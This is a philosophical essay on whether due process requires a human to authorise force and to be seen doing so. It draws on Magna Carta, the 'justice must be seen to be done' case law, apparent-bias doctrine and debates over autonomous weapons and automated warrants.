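# Must Force Be Authorised by People, and Be Seen to Be?

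## What the claim says

Due process is the procedure that a public authority owes a person before acting against them. It is one of the oldest ideas in English and American law, and it began as a restraint on force by kings who took land, imprisoned people or killed them without a court's judgment. For most of its history, nobody had to ask whether the decision-maker must be human, because nothing else could decide. Software can now grant or refuse an application, and some weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that due process requires a person to make each decision to use force. A related argument, based on the maxim that justice must be seen to be done, is that the decision should also look like a person's.

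It is easy to slide between these claims, so it helps to write them out:

1. A person must in fact take the decision to use force. This is the human-decision requirement.
2. A person must take the decision, and other people must be able to see that a person took it. This is the strict appearance requirement.
3. It is enough that a person appears to take the decision, whoever or whatever really takes it. This is the weak appearance requirement.

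Read literally, the maxim supports only the strict form. Nobody can see a magistrate read a file that she never opened, though she may well seem to have read it. The weak form should still be considered separately, even though it sounds odd stated baldly. People often defend visible human decisions by saying that they maintain public confidence, and confidence depends on what the public believes.

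### Force, and who authorises it

Force means physical coercion by or for a public authority, from arrest and eviction to killing. Much of the debate concerns weapons. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, asks for a human determination "in each and every case" of lethal force, because on his account due process includes an appeal to human understanding. But he adds that similar arguments might cover arrest, detention, deportation and eviction. (He also mentions healthcare and voting rights, which matter a great deal but are not force.)

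To authorise force is to decide that a particular use of it may go ahead. Carrying it out is a separate act, and a machine can do either. When the crew of a Predator drone fire a laser-guided missile, they authorise an attack that a machine largely carries out. The human-decision requirement allows this, and Asaro does not count the drone as an autonomous weapon. If police officers break down a door because software approved the raid, a machine has authorised force that people carry out, which the requirement forbids. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and Asaro counts a system as an autonomous weapon if it performs either "target" or "engage" without direct human control.

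Sometimes one person authorises force and uses it at the same moment, as when a constable pulls an attacker off a victim. When the two acts are separate, one can be public while the other is hidden. A firing squad traditionally includes one rifle loaded with blanks, so that nobody knows who fired the fatal shot, yet the sentence that authorised the shooting may be entirely public. The appearance requirement, in either form, applies to the authorisation, which in this case is the sentence.

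### What due process consists of

The usual starting point is Clause 39 of Magna Carta, the charter that rebellious barons forced on King John of England in 1215. It forbade the king to act against a free man unless the man's peers had lawfully judged him or "the law of the land" allowed it. "Peers" were his equals, the landowners of similar rank who owed attendance at a court and gave its judgments. According to the Magna Carta Project's commentary *Clause 39*, the clause restated a principle everyone already accepted, that a lawful court had to give judgment before anyone moved against a free man's life, limb or property.

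That doesn't necessarily imply a right to a human decision. The barons feared one man's will. In a case that came up in 1220, Henry II was said to have stripped Robert Belet, a Surrey landowner, of all his lands in anger over a sparrow-hawk. A person had made that decision, but with no basis except his temper. The courts of the time, by contrast, could settle the facts by ordeal or by battle, so that the judges did not decide them. Even then, as the Magna Carta Project explains, the court first gave judgment on which test to use and later on how the case should end, so people still made decisions before and after the test, but were bound by a procedure.

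The phrase "due process of law" comes from a statute of Edward III, *Liberty of Subject (1354)*, which protected every man, "of what Estate or Condition that he be", from dispossession, prison or death without "due Process of the Law". The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Due Process of Law* (2025) traces how the phrase reached the United States. Most American states kept the older wording, "the law of the land", but New York used "due process of law" in a statute of January 1787, and James Madison adopted New York's phrase in 1789 for what became the Fifth Amendment. The Fourteenth Amendment later extended the requirement to the states. Eberle writes in a history of the early case law that by 1868 due process meant notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision maker, which Americans generally expected to be a jury.

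A modern statement of the elements comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been cutting off welfare payments without first giving recipients a proper hearing, and the Court held that this violated the Constitution. Its opinion, together with the New York procedures it described, covers the five things that lawyers most often have in mind:

- Notice, in good time and with the reasons for the proposed action.
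- A hearing, at which the person can speak, offer evidence and confront hostile witnesses, with a lawyer if they choose to hire one.
- An impartial decider, who took no part in making the determination under review.
- Reasons: the decider must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the grounds of the decision.
- A way to appeal. New York already offered a fuller hearing later on, and review by a court after that, which is partly why the justices let the first hearing be informal.

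Judge Henry Friendly's well-known 1975 list, which Ballotpedia reproduces, begins with an unbiased tribunal and also includes the right to call witnesses and a record of the proceedings.

*Goldberg* concerned money, and its requirements do not apply to force unchanged. The justices said that the amount of process depends on how grievous the loss is, weighed against the government's interest in acting quickly. They also accepted that officials may sometimes act before holding a hearing, as when they seize food unfit to eat. Force often works like that. Police do not normally give a suspect a week's notice before breaking down the door, and the suspect's chance to answer comes later, in court. So of the five elements, the impartial decider may be the only one that protects the person before force is used. That partly explains why so much of the argument about machines concerns who or what fills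 that role.

Neither list includes a requirement that the decider be human. Not much follows from the omission, since the deciders in *Goldberg* were all human officials and the justices had no occasion to consider the question. But the human-decision requirement still needs an argument beyond an appeal to the standard list.

### Being legitimate and being thought legitimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". Confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding about appearances. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. This can be called perceived legitimacy. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate when it meets some standard that justifies its power. For the philosopher John Rawls, the power that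 most needs justifying is the power to coerce.

Either requirement can be met without the other. Someone posing as a magistrate may sign warrants for years that everyone obeys. A properly appointed magistrate may do careful work in a district where nobody trusts the court.

Writers can slip from one sense of legitimacy to the other within a couple of sentences. In *Strange Loops*, an article on human involvement in automated decisions, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) write that appearances can help ensure the legitimacy of systems. They support this by saying that people's *view* of a decision often depends on visible signs of regular and fair procedure. That may well be true, but it concerns perceived legitimacy, and a further step is needed to establish actual legitimacy.

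Some theorists doubt that the two senses divide neatly. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not when people merely believe it is legitimate. *Critical Responsiveness (2025)*, an essay in political philosophy, argues that a social scientist's description of a political situation can yield a verdict on its normative legitimacy without moral premises. If something like this is right, opinion surveys matter more than a strict separation would allow.

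It would not obviously help the weak appearance requirement, though. Suppose people believe that a magistrate ought to read every warrant, and are content because they think one does. If software in fact approves them all, the arrangement cannot be justified in terms of their beliefs, however content they are. A better defence of the weak form would be that acceptance itself is valuable, because a state whose subjects accept its decisions needs less violence to enforce them. That is a serious consideration, but it may not justify misleading the subjects.

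### Who decides, and who seems to

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also offer the most useful way to keep these questions separate. The usual question about an automated system is whether there is a human "in the loop". They add a second question, whether there *appears* to be one, and combine the two in a two-by-two grid.

Their definition of the human's role is fairly demanding. A machine first sorts the cases, and a person then exercises some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones, which can include overriding the machine. People who design, code or train the system do not count, so the definition rules out the argument that a human always decides because a human wrote the program. A programmer has not authorised a particular arrest, just as a legislator who voted for the criminal code has not.

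The article calls the four combinations manifest humanity (a person decides and appears to), skeuomorphic humanity (a machine decides behind a human appearance), faux automation (a person decides behind a mechanical appearance) and full automation (a machine decides and appears to). A skeuomorph is a design feature kept from an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In plainer terms, the four are open human decision, staged human decision, hidden human decision and open machine decision.

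A warrant makes a good test case. Police want to break down a door and arrest someone inside, and they need permission from a magistrate, a judicial officer who can refuse. The application can go four ways:

| | A person decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Open human decision: a magistrate reads the application and signs the warrant | Staged human decision: software approves the application over a magistrate's printed name |
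| **Software appears to decide** | Hidden human decision: a magistrate reads the application and decides, but the form looks automatic | Open machine decision: software approves the application, and the warrant names the software |

The three versions of the claim permit different decisions. The human-decision requirement permits both of the magistrate's decisions, including the one that looks automatic. The strict appearance requirement permits only the open human decision. The weak requirement permits the open human decision and the staged machine decision, but excludes the magistrate's careful decision that happens to look like a computer's. The weak requirement is therefore not just a diluted form of the human-decision requirement, since each permits a decision that the other forbids. The open machine decision is the only one that all three versions exclude, and it is also the only software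 decision that misleads nobody.

The person behind the door may be unable to tell some of these apart, because they get only a sheet of paper with a magistrate's name on it. The sheet could be much the same whether the magistrate spent an hour on the application or never saw it.

A magistrate who signs whatever the software recommends, without reading it, gives only nominal approval, which is sign-off by a person with no real influence on the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a similar case, a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who delivers bad news and has no authority to change it. They put the clerk among the staged cases, as a real person who is only part of the system's surface. Unlike the clerk, the magistrate has the power to refuse, but she does not use it. Because the definition depends on the influence a person actually exercises, her unread signatures belong in the same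 category. Asaro likewise treats a human as necessary but not sufficient, and wants the decider to have time to deliberate, training, adequate information and responsibility for the result.

Real cases will not fit the grid neatly, as its creators acknowledge in a footnote. For example, a magistrate may read only one application in ten, or skim them all. Appearances also depend on the observer. The police may know that software approves the warrants when the householder does not. Any statement of the strict requirement therefore has to specify who must be able to see that people authorise the force.

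Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that a staged human presence might occasionally be ideal. Their example is a robot that looks after ill and elderly people, who may benefit from care that feels human. This is about the best case for the weak requirement, but it is very different from an arrest. The patient gains something from the manner of the care itself. It is much less clear what the householder gains from a magistrate's name if there is no magistrate to whom they could object.

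### What kind of evidence could count

Asaro distinguishes the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. His version of the human-decision requirement is an answer to the moral question, and he holds that no measure of performance would justify replacing the human. A trial in which software approved fewer wrongful arrests than magistrates would therefore not affect his position, but it would weaken the case for anyone who wants magistrates because they make fewer mistakes. Statutes and judgments can show whether a legal system has adopted the requirement, but not whether it should. If the record of practice shows that magistrates mostly sign without reading, enforcing the requirement would mean changing the present system.

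Court decisions carry more weight for the strict appearance requirement, because judges have long had to say when a fair decision must also look fair. But those judges were ruling on human decision-makers. Even if the public must see that a judge was impartial, it takes a further argument to show that the public must also see that the judge was a person.

Experiments and surveys bear most directly on the weak requirement. If a researcher tells one group that a judge approved a warrant and another group that an algorithm did, the researcher has varied only what the participants believe. Usually the warrant is fictional. Such a study can measure how the appearance of a human decider affects perceived legitimacy, but it cannot show that having a real one matters. Even a large effect would support the weak requirement only for someone who already thinks perceived legitimacy is what counts. If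 the participants never learn that the judge's name was only for show, the study does not measure how they would react to finding out.

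## What courts mean when they say justice must be seen to be done

The modern wording of the maxim that justice must be seen to be done comes from an English motoring case. On 21 August 1923 Mr McCarthy's motorcycle collided with a motorcycle and side-car driven by Mr Whitworth. Whitworth and his wife said they were hurt, and a week later a firm of Hastings solicitors, Langham, Son & Douglas, wrote to claim damages. The police separately summoned McCarthy for dangerous driving, and he appeared before the local justices, lay magistrates who relied on a clerk for legal advice.

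The usual clerk, F. G. Langham, belonged to the firm that was pursuing a claim against McCarthy. Langham was on holiday. McCarthy's solicitor asked whether he was sitting and was told only that he had appointed a deputy. The deputy was Langham's brother and a partner in the same firm. When the justices withdrew to consider their decision, the deputy went with them, carrying the notes of the evidence in case they wanted help. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10 with costs. His solicitor then objected for the first time, saying he had found out who the deputy was when the justices left the room.

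*The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), a King's Bench Division law report, records that the justices swore they had reached their verdict without consulting the deputy, who had "scrupulously abstained" from mentioning the case. Lord Chief Justice Hewart accepted this but still quashed the conviction. He said it was fundamental that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", so the answer depended on "what might appear to be done", whatever the deputy had actually done in the consultation room.

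The ruling concerned a real conflict of interest as well as the appearance of one. The deputy was there to advise the justices on the law if they asked, but his firm's claim made him unfit to do so, which is why he kept quiet. Mr Justice Lush, agreeing with Hewart, objected to the deputy's presence in a position where he could not give impartial advice. The conflict did not affect the verdict, but nothing in the case suggests that the appearance of fairness can make up for actual unfairness.

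The court also said that the conviction would have stood if McCarthy or his solicitor had known about the deputy and kept silent, hoping for an acquittal. That is a little odd if the rule exists to protect public confidence, which a defendant has no obvious right to waive. It makes more sense if the protection belongs at least partly to the defendant.

### Where the phrase came from

Hewart relied on "a long line of cases" but did not name one. Oakes and Davies (2016), in *Justice Must Be Seen to Be Done*, point out that the older law looks rather different. Under *R v Rand* (1866), any financial interest in a case, however small, disqualified a magistrate, but any other bias did so only if someone showed that it was real. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, likewise dates the modern concern with appearances from Hewart's remark.

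Oakes and Davies look for the idea's source in the founding of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court at The Hague. Its planners had to decide whether a judge could sit when his own country was a party. The committee of jurists that drafted the court's statute in 1920 was confident that such a judge would be fair, but it still worried about suspicion, because justice "must not only be just, but appear so". The solution was to let a country add one of its nationals to the bench if the other country already had one there.

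Hewart was Attorney-General at the time and had advised that Britain should "absolutely refuse" to give the new court compulsory jurisdiction, so he probably knew the argument and may well have known the phrase. The link to him is circumstantial, and Oakes and Davies concede that they have no "smoking gun", since someone stole his papers after his death. But lawyers were certainly using very similar words three years before McCarthy's case.

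If this history is right, later courts made what Oakes and Davies call a category error. The planners at The Hague wanted judges to look independent of their governments, and independence depends on outside ties that other people can check. Domestic courts turned this into a general rule about whether a judge looks impartial, although impartiality is a state of mind. McCarthy's own case still fits the original concern quite well, since the deputy's partnership was a tie that anyone could have checked.

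### Open justice

Lawyers now quote the maxim to support the doctrines of open justice, which concerns whether the public can watch and report what a court does, and apparent bias, which concerns who may sit on a case.

The leading authority on open justice, the House of Lords' *Scott v Scott* (1913), is ten years older than the maxim that justice must be seen to be done. After a court annulled a marriage at a private hearing, the wife gave copies of the transcript to a few people, and a judge treated this as contempt. *Scott v Scott and release of court material*, from the law reporters' body ICLR, explains that the Lords had to decide whether a court could hear such a case in secret and, if so, whether it could also stop the parties from revealing what had happened.

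In a passage that the Bar Council reproduces, Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, said that anyone who wants secrecy must prove that the court cannot do justice by any means "short of the exclusion of the public". According to a lecture on the family courts, *A Priceless Inheritance*, the case established that the press and public may attend, with limited exceptions, and may normally publish what they hear.

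The usual argument for open courts is that spectators keep judges honest. ICLR's *To be heard in the dining hall…* notes that Lord Shaw, another of the judges in *Scott*, quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called publicity "the very soul of justice" and "the keenest spur to exertion". The German jurist Feuerbach also supported public trials, but according to Jung's *Justice must be seen to be done*, he thought that spectators without legal knowledge could not check very much.

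Public hearings are also rarer than the doctrine might suggest. Jung reports that only about 20 per cent of indictable cases in Germany reach one, because prosecutors drop many cases on conditions and courts deal with others by written order. When the parties strike a plea bargain in private, German law requires them to disclose it in open court afterwards, though critics could dismiss this as tokenism. Jung sees publicity as one means to transparency, and thinks a good record of the bargaining might serve as well if the public could use it to check that the bargain was fair.

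Even in a fully public trial, the public usually sees the hearing and the result, with whatever reasons the court gives, but not the deliberation. The justices in McCarthy left the courtroom to decide, and nobody complained about that.

### Apparent bias

Lord Denning, a senior English judge, said in 1968 that "justice must be rooted in confidence", and that people lose that confidence when they go away thinking that the judge was biased. English courts took a long time to agree on what this required. In *R v Gough* (1993) Lord Goff told courts to ask whether there was "a real danger of bias". He thought the court could stand in for the reasonable man, so it did not need to consider the question from anyone else's point of view.

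The present test comes from the House of Lords' *Porter v Magill* (2001). Dame Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster council in London, had promoted the sale of council homes in marginal wards, believing that owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative. An auditor held her and others liable for a loss of about £31 million. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* relates that she objected, among other things, to his giving a press conference during his investigation. Lord Hope said the question was whether a fair-minded and informed observer, knowing the facts, would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The Lords thought such an observer would not, and Porter lost.

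Australian courts set a lower threshold. Higgins and Levy (2021), in *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*, call it a "double might" because it is enough that the observer might reasonably fear that the judge "might not bring an impartial mind" to the case. The objector must still identify what could lead the judge to decide on something other than the merits and show a logical connection between that and the feared result, so it is not enough to say that the judge has an "interest".

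The American constitutional test is based on the risk of bias. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million against a coal company. Before the company appealed, its chief executive spent $3 million helping to elect a new justice to the state's highest court. The justice refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The US Supreme Court held that due process barred him from the case, without finding that he was actually biased. It reasoned that there is "a serious risk of actual bias" when someone with a personal stake in a case has had a significant and disproportionate influence in placing the judge on it. *Perceptions of Justice* (Bassett and Perschbacher, 2013) uses *Caperton* as its American example in a comparison with Canada, Britain, Australia and South Africa.

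In a later case, a Pennsylvania judge ruled on the death sentence of a man he had, as a prosecutor, authorised his office to charge with a capital crime. *The Psychology of Conflicts of Interest in Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) quotes the Supreme Court's conclusion that there is "an impermissible risk of actual bias" when a judge has had significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a crucial decision in the defendant's case. Having a human authorise the charge and a human review the sentence was not enough, because the same person did both.

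English judges may not follow their own test. Lakin (2025), in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, argues that they often invoke the observer's view but then reason like judges looking for actual unfairness. One of his examples is *R v Abdroikov* (2007), about police officers and a prosecution lawyer who had sat on juries. Lord Rodger, dissenting, would have upheld all the convictions, and he credited the observer with detailed knowledge of jury law. Yet in a lecture three years later, he warned that a judge who gives the observer too much inside knowledge "will be holding up a mirror to himself".

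Lakin concludes that the law makes better sense as a set of judgments about actual unfairness, and that courts earn public confidence by applying sound principles consistently. He accepts that this inverts Hewart's ruling. McCarthy's case is difficult for his view because the court believed the justices and still quashed the conviction. One could say that the *risk* of unfairness was itself unfair to McCarthy, which would bring English law close to *Caperton*.

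### The observer and the public

If the observer stands in for the public, researchers can check whether the public agrees with her. Higgins and Levy did this in February 2019 by surveying 1,028 people in the UK and 1,036 in Australia through the polling company Survation. Some of their questions simplified the facts of real disputes.

| Situation put to respondents | What happened in the real case | Would disqualify (UK) | Would disqualify (Australia) |
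|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted free legal services from a law firm representing one side | Judge could sit | 53% | 58% |
| Judge belongs to a Jewish association whose members have criticised Palestinian activists, and hears a Palestinian activist's asylum case | Judge could sit | 61% | 66% |
| Judge attended one party's fundraiser, and hears allegations against officials of a rival party | Commissioner stayed on | 50% | 51% |
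| Judge made findings against a tobacco company, and hears another case against it on the same issue | Judge could not sit | 38% | 32% |

More than half of the respondents in each country would have removed the judge in the dispute about free legal work, although the Court of Appeal had called it "unthinkable" that an informed observer would suspect him. Even more, about three-quarters, wanted a judge with shares in one of the companies to step down, and most said the same of a judge who only had a mortgage or an insurance policy with one.

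Such short questions leave out a good deal. When Higgins and Levy told respondents who would have disqualified the judge in the asylum case that there was no evidence she shared her fellow members' views, nearly a quarter changed their minds. The courts' observer knows all the relevant facts and is exceptionally fair-minded. In the House of Lords' *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), Lord Hope called this observer "a relative newcomer" to the law and admitted that many of us might struggle to match her. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in information, but it is hard to believe that all of it does, given how plain some of the questions were.

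It is also not obvious that courts should defer to the polls. The fundraiser question came from a real dispute in Australia over Dyson Heydon, who had agreed to speak at a Liberal Party event while leading an inquiry into trade unions. AUSPUBLAW's *Apprehended bias* (2015) found a wide gap between the public's standard and the one Heydon applied, but still argued against exposing the test to the "vagaries of public opinion". Higgins and Levy do not recommend that the law simply follow public opinion either. The Canadian scholar Fredrick Schumann goes further, arguing that courts use the observer to justify themselves in legal terms and do not seek the actual public's support at all. Oakes and Davies reply that a court cannot claim to need public confidence and then ignore what the public thinks. That seems right as a criticism of what courts say, but it does not change the law, under which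 judges still decide what would look bad to other people.

### Seen, or seeming

Meyerson (2015), in *Why Should Justice Be Seen to Be Done?*, distinguishes two meanings of "seen". The maxim is easy to defend if the word means "observed", since open proceedings protect people against arbitrary and partial decisions. It is more puzzling if it means that justice should *seem* to be done, because it is unclear why a court that acts justly should care what people believe about it.

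Her answer draws on research in social psychology into how people respond to authority. Much of that work follows the American psychologist Tom Tyler, author of *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to Bottoms and Tankebe's *Beyond Procedural Justice* (2012), he found that fair treatment during an encounter with the authorities particularly influenced whether people later complied. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, a national survey of Americans, compared several possible sources of the courts' standing. People cared whether courts found the truth and punished justly, but the strongest effect of fair procedure was direct, and it came mostly from a sense that judges were trustworthy and cared about members of the public.

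The political scientist James Gibson questioned whether fair procedure leads people to accept rulings they dislike, and *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy* defends the link in a reply to him. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether fair treatment causes trust in the courts, because people who already trust them may remember their treatment as fairer than it was.

Even if the link is real, Meyerson thinks it would be superficial to value fair-looking procedure simply because it keeps people quiet. She values it for a moral reason. When officials treat people in ways that are widely thought fair, they engage those people's sense of right and wrong and help them put self-interest aside. Blog of the APA's *Why care about fair legal procedures* (2024) contrasts her with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for whom procedures matter because they reduce mistakes, above all the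 conviction of innocent people. A follower of Dworkin could accept any procedure that made fewer such mistakes, however strange it looked, but Meyerson could not accept one so readily.

Still, her argument concerns judges who actually follow the procedures that people regard as fair. It gives a court reason to act fairly in a way that people can recognise, but not obviously a reason to pretend to be fair, even if nobody would notice the pretence.

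### From impartial judges to human ones

None of these courts had to decide whether a judge must be human. In the 1923 case, everyone in the justices' consultation room was human, including the person whose presence was improper. The appearance requirement follows from these cases only if we add a premise, and there are several candidates.

A critic can fairly object to the software that approves arrest warrants if nobody outside the system can find out how it decides. Transform Justice, a British charity, uses the maxim in this way against plans to put criminal cases through an automated online process, and asks how the public could scrutinise the process if it went wrong. This is a serious complaint about secrecy, and it applies equally to a magistrate who decides on the papers in a closed room and gives no reasons. It weakens if the authorities publish the software's rules, reasons and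 results. The staged human decision is the worst of the possible arrangements by the standard of openness, because the court would be hiding who or what had decided. To exclude all software, the critic would have to assume that outsiders can follow a person's reasons but never a machine's. This is doubtful as a general claim, since a program that rejects every application without a sworn statement is easier to follow than most magistrates.

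The law of bias does not require a human decision-maker either. Under the Australian test, the objector would have to say what might lead the software to decide other than on the merits, and how. That might be possible in a particular case, for example if the police wrote the program, or if the company that sells it earns more when it approves more raids. A court could treat those ties like the deputy clerk's, but merely being software is not a tie to anyone. English judges have also been reluctant to treat a judge's personal characteristics as grounds for suspicion. The Court of Appeal has said that it could not conceive of a sound objection based on a judge's religion, ethnic origin, gender, age or class. The analogy with software is loose, because the court was comparing people with people. The remedy for bias does not depend on that analogy. The justices said that if McCarthy's solicitor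 had objected in time, they would have borrowed a clerk without the conflict from a neighbouring division, and the equivalent for a compromised program might be a better program.

A third premise is that the public would have no confidence in a machine. Experiments comparing human and machine judges can test this. Even if it is true, courts do not apply the maxim by counting opinions. They let the judge with the free legal work carry on, although most people would have removed him. Someone who argues for banning machine judges because the public distrusts them is therefore asking courts to give public opinion more weight than they do now.

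The maxim's history offers a more promising argument. The planners at The Hague responded to suspicion by changing who sat on the bench, and Oakes and Davies want modern courts to do something similar, with judges who reflect the community they serve. Software belongs to no community, so a bench of software could hardly reflect one. But Oakes and Davies are concerned that judges come from too narrow a part of society, and they assume that judges will be people. To rule out software, one would have to add that only a member of the community may authorise force against another member, which is a claim about political equality and needs its own defence.

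The maxim would apply most broadly if a human decision were itself part of doing justice to the person at the door. Anyone who accepts this premise can apply Hewart's words directly and conclude that the public should be able to see that a person made the decision. This leads to the strict appearance requirement, not the weak one. Oakes and Davies say that a judge who only seems impartial does not give a defendant what due process requires. A magistrate who only seems to have decided would fail the householder in the same way.

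## Whether due process requires a human decider

Asaro defends the premise that a human decision is itself part of doing justice. His article is mainly about weapons, but its central argument concerns courts, and it would apply to an arrest warrant as readily as to a missile. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Law is always incomplete. However carefully someone drafts a rule, people still have to interpret it and judge whether it fits the case in front of them.
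2. Judges, lawyers and juries do this by weighing readings of the law that differ and sometimes contradict each other. No known computer system can do the same, and perhaps none ever could.
3. Due process is essentially the right to have this deliberation made publicly accountable. A person can question the rule, question whether it applies to them, and appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".
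4. Human judgement is therefore part of what a system of justice is, and more than a means of reaching correct answers.
5. So no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a person when the state decides about someone's rights.
6. Killing someone overrides the right to life, so each use of lethal force needs an informed and considered human decision.

Asaro's main example of the first step is the civilian who joins in the fighting. Soldiers may not normally target civilians, but a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses that protection. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and the civilian must intend it to support one side against the other. A man who fires a rifle at soldiers may meet all three, or he may be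 defending his family against unlawful violence. To tell which, someone has to understand the tactical situation, the likely effects of the act and the man's intentions. Asaro contrasts this with chess, where the rules leave nothing to interpret and a computer eventually beat the world champion.

### A claim about machines and a claim about justice

The second step is a factual claim from 2012, that no known system could do the task at all, and it is no longer true. Given a statute and two conflicting precedents, a current language model can explain the reading that each supports, argue for either, and choose one with reasons. It is still fair to ask how good the choices are, or whether the model understands the law as a judge does.

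The argument can hold without this step, because Asaro wants machines only to advise, even if they outperform people. If a computer could tell civilians from combatants more reliably than any soldier, or work out how to take a military objective with the least harm to civilians, Asaro thinks the army should give it to soldiers as an aid.

This would improve on soldiers working alone, since the machine would catch some of their errors. But the soldier's approval affects the outcome only when the two disagree, and if the machine is more reliable, the soldier will usually be the one who is wrong. Some of those mistakes will kill people. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to a meeting of weapons experts in Geneva, points out that anyone who insists on human decisions as a matter of principle has to accept this, and so must prefer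 a greater loss of life to a smaller one only because a machine was involved in the smaller one.

Asaro would not accept just any human decider, either. A poorly trained person who presses a button to approve each target on a scrolling list "may be no better than an automaton". He rejects the conclusion that a machine could then do the job just as well, because an army's ability to reduce people to the level of machines is no reason to judge the resulting decisions by a lower standard.

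### Does the principle assume its conclusion?

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step. Asaro supports that step by saying that a system of justice for humans must rely on human reason. This is close to saying that a judge has to be human, so anyone who doubts that will doubt this too. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, noticed the difficulty. In a passage that Asaro quotes, they call the objection hard to address because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not".

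One of his three replies is that the laws of war already contain the principle, because they address human combatants and call for judgement and compassion. The texts are written that way, but their drafters had no other kind of combatant in mind. The same problem arises with *Goldberg*, where every decider happened to be human.

He also argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that this can't be guaranteed without human control. But human control doesn't guarantee it either. Henry II was fully in control when he arbitrarily took Robert Belet's lands over a sparrow-hawk.

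I think his third reply, about responsibility, is the strongest of the three. In an army, authority passes down a chain of people. Each may delegate some of it to a subordinate but must then oversee that subordinate, and superiors can hold everyone in the chain to account. A machine is not a responsible agent, so a commander cannot delegate authority to it. This argument is not circular, because it gives a reason why whoever has the power to decide should also be liable for the decision. It may support less than Asaro wants, though. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon could be answerable for whatever it does, much as an owner answers for a dangerous dog. A human would then be responsible for each deployment without deciding on each target. Asaro notes the worry that blaming the operator might be unfair if the weapon is too unpredictable. That worry is serious, but it becomes less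 so as weapons become more predictable.

The third step of the argument also fits some kinds of force better than others. A suspect can question a rule before a human judge after an arrest, even if software authorised the arrest. Someone a missile is about to kill cannot question the decision to attack, whoever made it, and will have no hearing afterwards. So if due process is a right to argue back, it does not obviously explain why a person must decide on the attack. Lieblich makes the related complaint that people who invoke due process against autonomous weapons have not explained why it applies in war at all.

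### War as executive power

Lieblich and Benvenisti tried to supply the explanation in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) and developed it in a book chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). They treat modern war as a state's use of executive power against individuals. If that is right, the rules that bind officials in peacetime also apply to war to some extent, including the right to due process and the duty to exercise discretion before acting.

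In his talk, Lieblich concedes that older ideas of war did not allow for this. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, treated the enemy's citizens as part of the enemy and expected them to suffer the hardships of war. But most wars now are between a state and an armed group, often in a failing state or territory where no accountable government protects the civilians. The attacking army decides what happens to these people and may be the only body able to protect them. It is therefore in much the same position as an official with power over a member of the public.

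Officials who have discretion must consider each case, and they may not bind themselves in advance with a rule that prevents them from doing so. One reason is that considering a person's own case is a way of respecting them. The other is that nobody can foresee every situation, so officials who never adjust will decide badly in the long run. Lieblich finds a similar duty in the laws of war. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" in military operations, and he reads this as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger.

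On his account, an autonomous weapon breaks this duty because its program settles the decisions beforehand. The programmers used their own discretion, but they used it too early, which the rule forbids. An officer who deploys the weapon without being able to predict what it will do has not decided on its attacks, and a weapon whose behaviour the officer can predict exactly is too simple to comply with the laws of war. Programming the weapon to stop whenever a situation becomes complicated does not solve the problem, because recognising a complicated situation itself takes discretion.

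The dilemma is not quite convincing, because officers often know their subordinates well enough to trust them with a task without being able to predict everything they will do. An officer might come to know a weapon in the same way, at least for use in a simple setting such as the open sea. Lieblich does consider settings where only enemy soldiers are present, but he says that even there an attacker must not target soldiers who are out of the fight, and somebody has to judge whether a particular soldier is.

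His conclusion also holds only as long as machines lack "true" discretion, which he links to human-like metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. Strictly, then, he requires that the decider have discretion, not that it be human. He pictures machines as following rigid, predetermined patterns. That description fits many weapons well, but it fits poorly with software that responds to details no programmer anticipated, or a language model that revises a provisional answer when given a new fact. If this kind of revision counts as discretion, the argument no longer rules out every machine. If it doesn't, someone has to explain what "true" adds, and if "true" only means "human", the argument has become another version of Asaro's fourth step.

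### Soldiers under orders

Soldiers may not have this kind of discretion either. The philosopher Joseph Raz described orders as exclusionary reasons. An order gives the recipient a reason to act and a reason to disregard certain other considerations, such as their own opinion of whether the act is wise. If every private had to weigh the merits again, giving orders would have little point.

The criminal law partly reflects this. A soldier who commits a crime under orders may have a defence, even if the order would have failed the tests that courts apply to officials' decisions. Soldiers have to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders, which they are supposed to recognise without careful weighing. Just Security quotes an Israeli formula that refers to "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart". On this view, feeling distinguishes a soldier from an autonomous weapon much more than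 reasoning does.

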